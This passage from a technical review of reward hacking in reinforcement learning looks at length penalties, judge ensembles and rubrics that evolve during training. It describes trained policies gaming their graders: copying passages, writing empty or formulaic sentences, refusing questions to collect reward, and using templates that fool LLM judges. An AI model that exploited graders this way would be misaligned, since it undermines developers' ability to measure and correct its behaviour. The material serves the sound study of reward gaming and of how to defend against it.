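TriviaQA is a set of factual questions that the policy answers in its own words. AUROC is the probability that the policy states more confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so an AUROC of 0.5 would mean its confidence was uninformative. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success. Sycophancy showed no statistically significant change.

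The loss of accuracy is much more serious than the small rise in confidence. The policy's answers were 17% shorter, but it got about 15 more questions wrong out of every 100.

The runs with λ = 0 show that the penalty caused the damage, rather than reinforcement learning on this reward model alone. These runs used the same starting policy, reward model and training method, but confidence, AUROC and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the levels the model had before training. Each setting was run with four seeds, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

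How the penalty caused the damage is less clear. Lamparth and colleagues describe it as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence, because reward models also tend to favour confident answers. A simpler explanation is that hedges add length, so a policy under pressure to be brief would drop "I'm not certain, but" even if confidence had no effect on the reward. Short answers also leave less room for reasoning, which could lower accuracy directly. Repeating the experiment with a reward that doesn't depend on confidence would help distinguish these explanations.

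Length is also related to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 answers by eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the post. A length penalty might therefore favour siding with the user, although no such effect was measurable in the Llama runs.

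### Five possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing two policies, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They look at the change in true quality and at whether any other spurious feature has changed. (A feature is spurious if it has no bearing on quality once the other features are known.)

| Outcome | True quality | Other spurious features |
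|---|---|---|
| Success | Rises | No change |
| Success with side effects | Rises | At least one changes |
| Substitution | Falls or stays the same | At least one changes |
| Overcorrection | Falls | No change |
| No effect | Stays the same | No change |

The length penalty on Llama counts as harmful substitution, since confidence rose and accuracy fell. A penalty can overcorrect because it is too large, in which case a smaller one may work. It can also overcorrect because the feature was partly useful, as length is when a longer answer explains more. A smaller penalty generally can't fix that, because any penalty on length also penalises the extra explanation.

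The definition of substitution is broad because it counts a change in either direction. A length penalty that left quality the same and made answers less flattering would therefore qualify, although most developers would welcome that result.

### Why a fixed test set can't tell them apart

Developers usually check a corrected reward on a fixed set of answers, for example by measuring how often it scores the better of two answers higher, or how strongly it still correlates with length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such measurement can reliably distinguish success, success with side effects, substitution and overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the set.

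Their proof keeps the reward, the correction and the test set fixed and changes only the developer's starting policy. Every score on the test set therefore stays the same, but each of the four starting policies leads to a different outcome.

Two features are enough to see why. Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of length and confidence, and that these features follow a bell curve in the starting policy's answers. Training with a KL penalty of weight β then shifts the average of each feature, by an amount that depends on how the features vary together. Removing a reward of *g* points per unit of length changes average confidence by

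$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{g}{\beta}\,\text{Cov}(\text{length},\text{confidence}),$$

where the covariance is positive if the starting policy's longer answers tend to be more confident and negative if they tend to hedge more. In the first case the correction lowers confidence, and in the second it raises it. The test set usually contains other models' answers, in which the relationship may be different.

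The same formula applies to accuracy, which stands for true quality in this made-up example. To keep the numbers simple, *g*/β is 1 and every feature is measured in standard deviations.

| Starting policy | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
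| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
| C | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Policy C resembles the Llama experiment. Its longer answers hedge more and are more often right, so rewarding length less makes it more confident and less accurate. The change in confidence doesn't depend on how much the reward model rewards confidence, because the confidence term is the same before and after the correction and cancels out. At least in this simple model, a length correction can cause overconfidence even if the reward model has no bias towards confidence.

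The theorem shows that such cases exist but not how common they are, and a good score on a fixed test set may still be evidence that success is more likely. The proof doesn't apply to a test set made from the starting policy's own answers, because the four policies would then produce four different test sets. In the simple model, a developer could estimate the covariances from such answers and predict the side effects before training.

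There is some evidence that the gap matters in practice. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy.

Scores based on rankings also don't reflect changes in scale. Doubling every reward doesn't change the ranking of answers, but if the KL penalty stays the same, it doubles the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. This matters less with GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels a uniform change of scale.

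### What else to measure

A second theorem gives measurements that are sufficient to identify the outcome. The developer collects answers from the policy trained on the original reward and from the policy trained on the corrected reward, then measures the average true quality and the average of every other spurious feature in each set.

This result is less impressive than the first, because the five outcomes are defined by exactly these averages. It also relies on some demanding assumptions:

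- The developer can measure true quality and has a complete list of the spurious features.
- None of the features duplicates another, and each can vary while the others stay fixed.
- Rewards and features stay within finite limits, and each policy is the best possible one for its reward and KL penalty.

The first assumption is the hardest to meet, and Lamparth and colleagues themselves had to use accuracy on factual questions as a proxy for true quality. They acknowledge that a clean result would rule out substitution only among the measured features. Averages can also hide changes. If half of a policy's answers became more confident and the other half less so, the average might not move.

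In practice, they recommend a less demanding check, either a short training run on the corrected reward or best-of-*N* selection, in which the policy writes *N* answers and the reward model picks one. They advise developers to run it with at least two starting policies from different model families and to report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. This check would have revealed the problem with the Llama policy.

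### Re-testing published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues applied this approach to two existing methods, using five reward models and best-of-*N* selection. The first method, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025), fits a smooth curve to reward as a function of length and subtracts that curve from the reward. On AlpacaEval, the general conversation benchmark, this reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled answers to all the prompts.

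Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them this bias was larger than the original one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five reward models favoured longer answers after the correction, and the four strongest did so more than before.

GRPO and best-of-*N* both compare answers to the same prompt, so a length bias affects training through differences within a prompt. A correlation between length and reward that is pooled across prompts also includes differences between prompts, such as essay requests getting longer answers than requests for a date. A correction can remove the pooled correlation by adjusting for those differences and still leave a length bias among answers to the same essay request.

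The effect on quality was mixed. Length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates fell for two reward models and rose for two others, and GSM8K accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one. The second method finds a feature inside the reward model and removes it, and comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. It improved quality for four of the five reward models and failed for the other. These corrections are often useful, but a developer can't assume that one will work on a new reward model.

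Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 papers that propose or test corrections for reward biases. In five of them, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of them the evidence comes from the re-test. Another 12 reported that the quality of a policy's answers improved, but didn't track enough other features to rule out side effects. The remaining 13 didn't measure the quality of a policy's answers. None of the 30 measured confidence after training, even though shorter answers leave less room for hedging. The survey shows that the evidence for these methods is incomplete, not that most of them fail.

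### Penalising copied text

In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found a clearer case of substitution. They trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages. The reward was the share of sentences in the answer that a checking model judged to be supported by the passages. A policy can easily game this reward by copying from the passages, since a copied sentence is almost certain to be supported.

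The table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B on one set of questions. An empty sentence is one that the checker accepts from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. All columns except length are percentages.

| Training | Reward | Correct answers | Copied words | Refusals | Empty sentences | Length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 | 73.5 |
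| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 | 13.7 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 | 60.0 |
| GRPO with a copying penalty | 92.0 | 20.2 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 | 36.9 |

With ordinary GRPO, the policy learned to copy short passages. The copying penalty stopped that, but the policy then declined to answer almost two thirds of the questions and gave even fewer correct answers than the policy that copied. Its reward was still higher than the starting model's. The KL penalty did the least damage, mostly by keeping the policy close to the starting model.

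This is stronger evidence of substitution than the Llama experiment in one respect. Dropping hedges, as the Llama policy did, directly saves words. This policy could have avoided copying by writing its own informative sentences, but it mainly refused and wrote empty sentences, which the checker also accepted.

Pham and colleagues' own remedy gives a sentence credit only if the policy wrote it, it says more than the question does, and the passages support it. The method also replaces GRPO's comparison between whole answers with a comparison between sentences, so a copied sentence can't benefit from being in an otherwise good answer.

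They tested this on four models and five sets of questions. In the typical case, the share of unsupported claims among the sentences the policy wrote itself fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. None of the shortcuts in the table became more common. But two language-model judges rated the full answers only about as good as the starting model's.

### Do these results apply to LLM judges?

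The Llama policy was trained on a reward model, which outputs a number without using instructions or a rubric. The theorems also apply to LLM judges, because they cover any reward that is a single number, including a rubric score. The experimental result is less certain to carry over, because the experiment used one reward model and one small policy, and none of these studies repeated it with an LLM judge.

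A similar result seems likely for holistic scores, since many LLM judges also favour length and confidence. The checker in Pham and colleagues' study is closer to an LLM judge than Skywork is, because it reads a sentence and some passages and estimates whether the passages support the sentence.

With rubrics, the policy has less reason to respond to a length penalty by becoming more confident, because a confident tone satisfies few criteria. But the penalty may push it to mention topics instead of explaining them, since judges often give a mention full credit. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a tighter length limit on medical answers did little to help the policy get the main decision right. The penalty would also have to be much smaller than 4 points per 100 tokens, which would overwhelm a rubric reward that usually runs from 0 to 1.

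*BiasReducer* (2026) corrects several biases in reward models together. A version that chooses one correction improved accuracy on three tests of bias by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 percentage points on average, and a version that combines several did better still. These are fixed test sets, so the first theorem applies to them too. But the researchers also trained two small policies with GRPO and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the answers for quality, unnecessary length and sycophancy. That is close to what Lamparth and colleagues recommend, although those ratings could miss a rise in confidence like the one in the Llama policy.

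A list of corrections written before training can't include flaws that the policy develops later. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) instead has a language model search the policy's high-scoring answers for new flaws during training.

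## Ensembles of judges

A penalty can only correct a bias that the developer already knows about. An ensemble, in which several judges score every answer, doesn't require that knowledge. If the judges have different weaknesses, text that misleads one shouldn't mislead the others. Whether the judges make the same mistakes matters much more than how their scores are combined.

### Ways to combine judges

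Suppose three judges check whether an answer meets each criterion. Each judge wrongly credits 10% of the criteria the answer doesn't meet and wrongly rejects 10% of those it does. The table shows the errors of their combined verdict.

| Rule | False credit, independent errors | False rejection, independent errors | Either, if all three always err together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 10% | 10% | 10% |
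| Majority | 2.8% | 2.8% | 10% |
| Unanimity | 0.1% | 27.1% | 10% |

Requiring every judge to award the point nearly eliminates false credit if the judges' errors are independent, but an honest answer then loses the point whenever any judge makes a mistake. For scores on a scale, taking the lowest score works like requiring unanimity, and taking the median works like a majority vote.

Averaging the three judges' scores leaves the average false credit at 10%, but each misled judge adds only a third of a point. This helps when answers differ in quality, because a third of a point is less likely than a full point to outweigh a real difference. It doesn't help when answers are otherwise equal, because GRPO then gives an extra third of a point the same advantage as an extra full point.

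A disagreement penalty subtracts a multiple of the spread between the judges' scores from their mean. If three judges score an answer 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the mean is 0.70, the minimum is 0.30, and the mean minus one standard deviation is 0.42. The penalty lowers the reward for an answer that has misled two judges, but it also lowers the reward for a good answer that one judge has misunderstood.

With rubrics, the result also depends on whether the developer combines the judges' verdicts on each criterion or their total scores. Suppose an answer meets none of three equally weighted criteria, and each of three judges wrongly credits a different one. Every judge's total is 0.33, so the mean, median and minimum are also 0.33. A majority vote on each criterion gives the correct score of zero.

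### The arithmetic of shared errors

The figures for independent errors are too optimistic, because judges' errors are correlated. Suppose *k* judges have errors of equal variance, and any two have a correlation of ρ. Each judge's error then behaves like the sum of a shared part, with a fraction ρ of the variance, and a part of its own. Averaging divides the variance of the judges' own parts by *k* and leaves the shared part alone:

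$$\frac{\text{variance of the mean's error}}{\text{variance of one judge's error}} = \rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}$$

| Correlation | 1 judge | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging three judges reduces the error variance to 0.73 of a single judge's, and adding more judges cannot reduce it below 0.6. The typical size of an error is the square root of the variance, so even an unlimited panel makes errors only 23% smaller.

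A panel of *k* judges whose errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ is equivalent to *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent judges. This number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.7 when ρ is 0.6.

Averaging does not remove a bias that every judge shares. If each judge gives long answers ten extra points, the mean, median and minimum scores for those answers also rise by ten points.

### Ensembles of reward models

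Researchers first tried ensembles on reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) adapted the experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, replacing the single proxy reward model with five that differed only in their random seeds. In some runs they mislabelled 25% of the training pairs to imitate disagreement among human raters.

When the ensemble picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, taking the minimum of its members' scores or penalising disagreement among them prevented over-optimisation. Averaging the scores did not prevent it when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, taking the minimum or penalising disagreement reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty then prevented it with almost no loss of quality, whereas a single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large and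 lost quality.

This set-up favours ensembles. The gold reward model both labelled the training data and scored the results, so if it had a bias towards length, longer answers would have counted as better. The experiment could detect errors from small models and noisy labels, but not a bias that all the reward models had learned from people.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data for two of their three tasks and reached a less favourable conclusion. They compared reward models that shared their pretraining (initial training on large amounts of text) with ones pretrained with different random seeds. For Reddit posts, they selected the best of many summaries and measured how often a larger reward model preferred it to the original policy's summary. The rate was 85.3% on average for a single reward model, 87.3% for five with shared pretraining,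 and 90% for five with separate pretraining.

The ensembles still failed whenever all their members gave high scores to the same feature. Policies trained to be helpful wrote roughly 50% of their answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the human data. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which avoided the risk of getting them wrong.

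Disagreement between the reward models generally grew during training, but they all gave high scores to the lists and the long summaries, so a penalty for disagreement would not have caught these habits. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the scores in an ensemble differ on borderline cases similar to its training data, while on very unusual answers all its members can make the same wrong extrapolation.

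Training and running five reward models takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for alternatives that need less. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several, including one network with several output layers, sets of small adapters, and a single model made by averaging the weights of several reward models. Ensemble members that share most of a network probably also share more of their mistakes, as the results for shared pretraining suggest.

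### Mixing families or adding copies

LLM judges from different companies should make less similar errors than judges that differ only in random seed. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people.

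In a panel of nine judges, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could raise that number to at most about 2.6. Five judges provided 90% of the benefit of nine. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together.

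The ambiguity of some items is not the main explanation, although a judge that disagrees with a slim majority of people hasn't clearly made a mistake. On items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. On a separate set of preference pairs with fixed correct answers, they were equivalent to 2.0.

Mixing model families helped little. Pairs of models from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different companies. By the formula above, five judges from one family would be worth 1.8 independent judges, and five from different families would be worth 2.0. The three most similar pairs all came from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most similar (0.60). Family mattered more on the preference pairs, where the gap in correlation was 0.11 instead of 0.05.

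More capable judges may be even more alike. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models on multiple-choice questions. Accurate models often agree because they are both right, so the researchers measured how much more two models agreed than their accuracy would predict. They compared each model with others of similar ability from different developers, and the excess agreement rose with ability. These models are from 2025 or earlier, so the trend may have changed since. If it has continued, replacing every member of a panel with a stronger model would reduce errors but make the remaining ones harder to catch.

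Calling the same judge several times is the weakest option because it can only average out random variation. In the HealthBench comparison of separate and joint grading, there was little variation to average out, since the judges almost always repeated their own verdicts.

Model families differ greatly in how they respond to some tricks. Qwen2.5-72B accepted about half of the near-empty answers that Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested, while Claude 4 Sonnet accepted almost none. A rule requiring both judges to accept an answer would have blocked almost all of them. Correlations between judges on ordinary items can therefore understate how well a mixed panel protects against a particular exploit. They can also overstate its protection against a trick that works on every judge.

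### Four judges and the same late collapse

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used an ensemble of LLM judges to train Qwen3-4B-Base to solve school mathematics problems. They asked a judge that didn't have the solution "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes".

The policy first served as its own judge. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as high as with training on the correct answers. When training continued for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, with repeated final answers and lines such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

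The researchers then added three judges from other families: Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. They used the average of the four logarithms as the reward. The reward became noticeably smoother, but the same late collapse followed. The policy had found templates that most of the judges accepted.

The averaging rule doesn't easily explain this failure, because averaging logarithms gives a dissenting judge a lot of weight. If three judges put the probability of "Yes" at 0.99 and one at 0.01, the ordinary mean is 0.75, but averaging the logarithms gives only 0.31. A judge that firmly rejected the templates should have removed the incentive to use them, provided it accepted honest solutions, since training compares answers to the same problem and rejecting both would favor neither.

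These judges were small, and one of them was the policy itself, so a stronger panel might have resisted gaming for longer. Giving the judge some correct answers worked much better than adding three judges. In the experiment with the policy as its own judge, the researchers included the correct answer in the judge's prompt for 10% of the problems, and accuracy stayed stable. When they did so for just 1% of problems, accuracy declined only slightly. This remedy doesn't work for essays and research reports, which have no correct answer to include.

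### How hard a policy can search

The collapse came only after long training, which suggests that an ensemble may be safe up to some amount of optimisation. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate a limit for a simple case, in which a developer samples *K* answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. On average, the ensemble overstates the quality of the chosen answer by no more than

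$$\bar b + \sqrt{2v\log K},$$

where *v* limits the variance of the ensemble's average error. The term *b̄* is an offset that applies equally to every answer to the prompt, so it doesn't affect which answer wins. The chosen answer's true quality falls short of the best available answer's by at most twice the square-root term, again on average.

Combining this with the correlation formula shows how much extra search an ensemble allows. If one judge reaches the limit when choosing among 16 answers, three judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 reach it at 44 answers, and an unlimited number of such judges reach it at about 100. Three judges with independent errors reach it at 4,096.

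The guarantee depends on three main assumptions:

- The judges' scores are on a common scale.
- Large errors are no more frequent than a bell curve with variance *v* would allow.
- This remains true for every answer in the search, including answers that the search produces in response to earlier scores.

Reinforcement learning is likely to break the last assumption, because the policy moves towards answers that the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab say their result doesn't cover a policy that keeps changing in this way. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining why correlation matters than for setting a safety limit for training.

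They also prove that a panel's scores can't reveal an error that all its members share. If every judge gives padded answers ten extra points, the scores are the same as if padded answers really were ten points better. Judges disagree only because of their individual errors, which averaging already reduces. Finding a shared error requires outside evidence, such as human labels or a test. A single reference judge is imperfect evidence, because its own random mistakes look like an error shared by the whole panel.

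The experiments give modest support for ensembles. The errors stayed within the limits in all 120 simulated settings, but the simulations used bell-shaped errors, so they mainly check the mathematics. The more realistic test used all 31 combinations of five reward models to choose among 32 answers to school mathematics problems. The answers came from a very small model that was right only 3% of the time.

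On the 120 test problems, the best single reward model chose a correct answer 7.5% of the time, and using the mean score of all five models raised this to 10.0%. Using the minimum score or penalizing disagreement raised it to 10.8%, but no rule was reliably better than the mean. A perfect judge would have reached 36.7%. The full ensemble beat the average single model by 2.8 percentage points, but the low end of the margin of error was close to zero.

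In another test, four reward models from three families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. Using all four instead of one reduced the overestimate of the chosen answer's quality by 33% to 46%, but reduced the shortfall in that answer's quality by only 10% to 16%. An ensemble can make the reward a more accurate estimate without making the policy's answers much better. The test used a held-out reward model as a proxy for true quality, so that model's errors may have made the four look more alike than they are.

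### What a jury does to a blind spot

False rejections can also shape a policy, and strict rules such as unanimity make them more common. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied which of a judge's errors a policy carries over to new questions. In 814 training runs, two policies with 7 to 8 billion parameters learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5.

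At their default settings, the judges accepted so many wrong answers that the policies never learned to express uncertainty. The researchers therefore made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, the judges accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. The strict judges rejected many correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Rome for the Roman Republic. Only 12 of Llama's correct training answers named such capitals, and one judge rejected 11 of them. After training, Llama answered "I don't know" for 98% of the former capitals it could previously name, none of which had appeared in training. It still gave the right capital for 94% of these when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

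Yue and Vance then used a majority vote of five judges, again set to accept 35% of answers. AUROC here measures how well a judge's scores separate correct answers from wrong ones.

| Measure | Qwen policy | Llama policy |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, single judges | 0.90–0.94 | 0.82–0.87 |
| AUROC, jury of five | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Known former capitals refused, single judges | 53–82% | 89–98% |
| Known former capitals refused, jury of five | 85% | 95% |

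The jury was better than its members at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, yet it did about as much damage as the worst of them. The judges tended to make the same mistakes. When one of the four rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases.

When a judge wrongly accepted an answer, the policy mostly memorised it for that one question. The effect of this false credit on new questions was 9% as large as on training questions when only one judge accepted the wrong answer, compared with 26% for wrong answers that the judges tended to accept in common. A jury is good at removing the errors of individual judges, but shared errors spread further to new questions, partly because they follow something visible in the question or in the form of the answer, such as its length.

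A less strict jury might do better. When the researchers loosened the jury to accept as many wrong answers as single judges did at a more moderate setting, it rejected 16% of the Qwen policy's correct answers, compared with 26% to 29% for the single judges. It also rejected fewer of the answers about former capitals. The researchers didn't train a policy with this version, so the study doesn't show how much of the blind spot would have remained. The study also covers only short answers, and a policy writing essays has no equivalent of the half-point it could safely earn by answering "I don't know".

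### When an ensemble is worth its cost

Judge calls grow in proportion to the number of judges. With 16 answers per prompt, a panel of three requires 48 calls if each judge checks the whole rubric at once, and 1,248 if each checks 26 criteria separately. Each of Yue and Vance's runs needed up to 30,720 verdicts, so five live judges would have required up to 153,600 calls. The researchers instead computed the jury's verdicts once, on the untrained policy's answers, and reused them. Reusing verdicts works for short answers that recur, but each new essay needs new ones.

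The money spent on a panel could instead pay for one better judge. One call to Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least as much as 20 similar calls to gpt-4o-mini, but 20 judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to only 1.6 independent ones. In Kohli's tests, the best single judge matched or beat the panel of nine on every task. Identifying that judge requires labelled examples, but so does checking whether a panel's errors are independent. Researchers sometimes describe training on random parts of a rubric as an implicit ensemble. This needs no extra calls, but a single judge still reads every criterion.

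An ensemble is most likely to be worthwhile when the judges are about equally good, come from different families and fail on different answers. Three to five judges are then enough. An ensemble is also a reasonable precaution when a developer can't tell which judge has an exploitable weakness, as with the near-empty answers. Kohli's estimate of the panel's independence became stable after about 200 labelled items, so checking independence in advance is practical. Some of those items should come from late in a trial training run, because the lists and overlong summaries in Eisenstein and colleagues' study became common only as the policy trained.

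An ensemble can make matters worse if its judges approve of the same bad answers. The reward becomes smoother and the judges agree more often, which makes the reward look more trustworthy even though the policy is still learning to exploit them. For example, the Llama policy's invented rules misled both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1, so adding GPT-4.1 to the reward might not have prevented this exploit.

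An extra judge may therefore be more useful for evaluation than as part of the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues, for example, used their three-model panel only for evaluation. A judge in this role has to grade only a sample of answers at intervals, and the policy never trains on its scores.

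## Rewriting the rubric while the policy trains

Adding judges doesn't help if the rubric has the wrong criteria, because every judge applies the same ones. Even a good rubric becomes less useful as training goes on. For example, a criterion that checks a painkiller's dose no longer separates better answers from worse ones once they all state the dose correctly. Meanwhile, the policy may have started to pad its answers, which the rubric may not penalize.

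Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), mostly at Alibaba, measured how often a fixed rubric misleads training. They trained Qwen3.5-4B for 500 steps on rubrics from five fields, including medicine and writing. Their reference judge, Claude Sonnet 5, compared pairs of answers without seeing the rubric. At the end of training, the reward ranked only 38.4% of pairs in the same order as the judge. It gave both answers the same score in 27.6% of pairs and gave the higher score to the answer the judge ranked lower in 19.8%. In the other 14.2%, it scored one answer higher although the judge ranked them equally.

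Several methods try to prevent this by changing the rubric during training. They mostly follow the same loop:

1. The policy writes several answers to a prompt.
2. A language model, the rubric writer, compares them with one another or with an outside answer and looks for differences that the rubric misses.
3. The rubric writer adds criteria, and in some methods it also rewrites or removes old ones.
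4. The judge scores answers with the revised rubric, and the policy trains on those scores.

### Online Rubrics Elicitation

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky, and two answers both mention it. One adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which the researchers consider useful, and the other adds an irrelevant fact about solubility in acid. Both get full marks, but a rubric writer that has read both answers can write a criterion that separates them.

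The method starts from a rubric written by people. At each training step, the current policy writes eight answers to a prompt and a control policy writes eight more. The control is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answers in eight pairs, one from each policy, and writes weighted criteria for differences that the rubric doesn't cover. It is prompted to base every criterion on one of the two answers and to focus on what separates helpful answers from those that game the system. After it merges duplicates, about eight new criteria remain. GPT-4.1-mini then scores the current policy's answers on the old and new criteria together.

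Rezaei and colleagues justify the method with a bound. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, some of them missing from the rubric. The error in the training update is then at most

$$\lVert g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{rubric}} \rVert \le C \sum_{\text{missing}} |w_k|,$$

where each *g* is the update that the corresponding reward would produce, *w*<sub>k</sub> is the weight of a missing criterion, and *C* depends on the policy. Adding a missing criterion lowers the bound. But the argument assumes that the judge applies every criterion correctly and that each new criterion really is part of the true reward. A mistaken criterion would add an error of its own.

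The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts and on 1,864 expert prompts in science and mathematics. The table's first three columns of results come from the general prompts, and the last comes from the expert prompts. All figures are percentages.

| Training reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
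| Holistic score | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 | 34.5 |
| Rubrics by o3-mini | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 36.6 |
| Rubrics by people | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| The same, plus fixed general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| The same, plus criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| The same, plus criteria from pairs (control: starting model) | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
| The same, plus criteria from pairs (control: previous policy) | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

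Criteria drawn from pairs of answers did better than criteria drawn from single answers on every measure here, so comparing answers seems to help. The gain over human rubrics on GPQA-Diamond is only three or four of its 198 questions.

The length-adjusted column is the most relevant to gaming. Human rubrics raised the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate by 16 points but left the adjusted rate unchanged, which suggests that the judge mainly rewarded longer answers. Criteria from pairs did raise the adjusted rate, but only by 2 to 3 points, compared with 25 points in the first column. Rezaei and colleagues didn't measure gaming directly, and the benchmark and rubric scores they report don't show whether the policy exploited its judge less.

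### DR Tulu's rubric buffer

Writing rubrics for research reports also requires facts, so before training, Shao and colleagues run a web search on each question and have GPT-4.1 write a first set of criteria from the results. These criteria stay in use throughout training. At every step, GPT-4.1 reads all the policy's answers to a question, along with the sources found for each one, and writes new positive and negative criteria. The positive criteria reward strengths or relevant facts that the rubric doesn't yet cover, and the negative ones penalise bad behaviour, such as copying sources word for word to improve the citation score.

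New criteria go into a buffer, which would soon grow very large without pruning. After each round of scoring, the method deletes any criterion on which all the answers got the same score. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps a fixed number from the top.

Shao and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, which averaged 31.9 on four report-writing benchmarks when given search tools. Training it to imitate GPT-5's searches and answers raised the average to 53.9, and reinforcement learning raised it to 65.6, slightly above OpenAI's Deep Research at 64.9. The evolving criteria account for only a small part of the improvement. In runs of up to 2,500 steps, models trained on only the first set of criteria scored at most 2 points lower than those trained on evolving criteria, although the gap was still widening.

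The quality of the initial rubrics also mattered. In 500-step runs with fixed criteria, a model that started at 54.7 reached 54.8 with one general rubric, 55.6 with rubrics GPT-4.1 wrote without a search, and 56.7 with rubrics based on a search.

These are all benchmark scores. Shao and colleagues describe the copying habit but don't report how common it was or whether the negative criteria stopped it. They do mention that a higher training reward didn't always mean higher benchmark scores.

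Pruning by standard deviation has two likely drawbacks. Once a negative criterion has eliminated the behavior it penalizes, every answer gets the same score on it, so the method deletes the criterion and the behavior can return. A criterion can also have a large spread without measuring quality. If half the answers meet it only by praising themselves, its spread is as large as it can be.

### What triggers a change and what anchors it

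Later methods differ in what triggers a rubric change and in how they keep the changes tied to quality. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) trains the rubric writer alongside the policy. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy's best-scoring answer with one by a stronger model. *AMARIS* keeps a memory of past failures. HarnessRL, by Wang and colleagues, tests each change before adopting it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* introduces Dynalize, which leaves a reward model in place and adds penalties for the exploits it finds.

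| Method | When the criteria change | What anchors the changes | Evidence on gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Rubrics Elicitation | Every step | An earlier policy's answers | Benchmark scores only |
| DR Tulu | Every step | Search results and the group's answers | Benchmark scores only |
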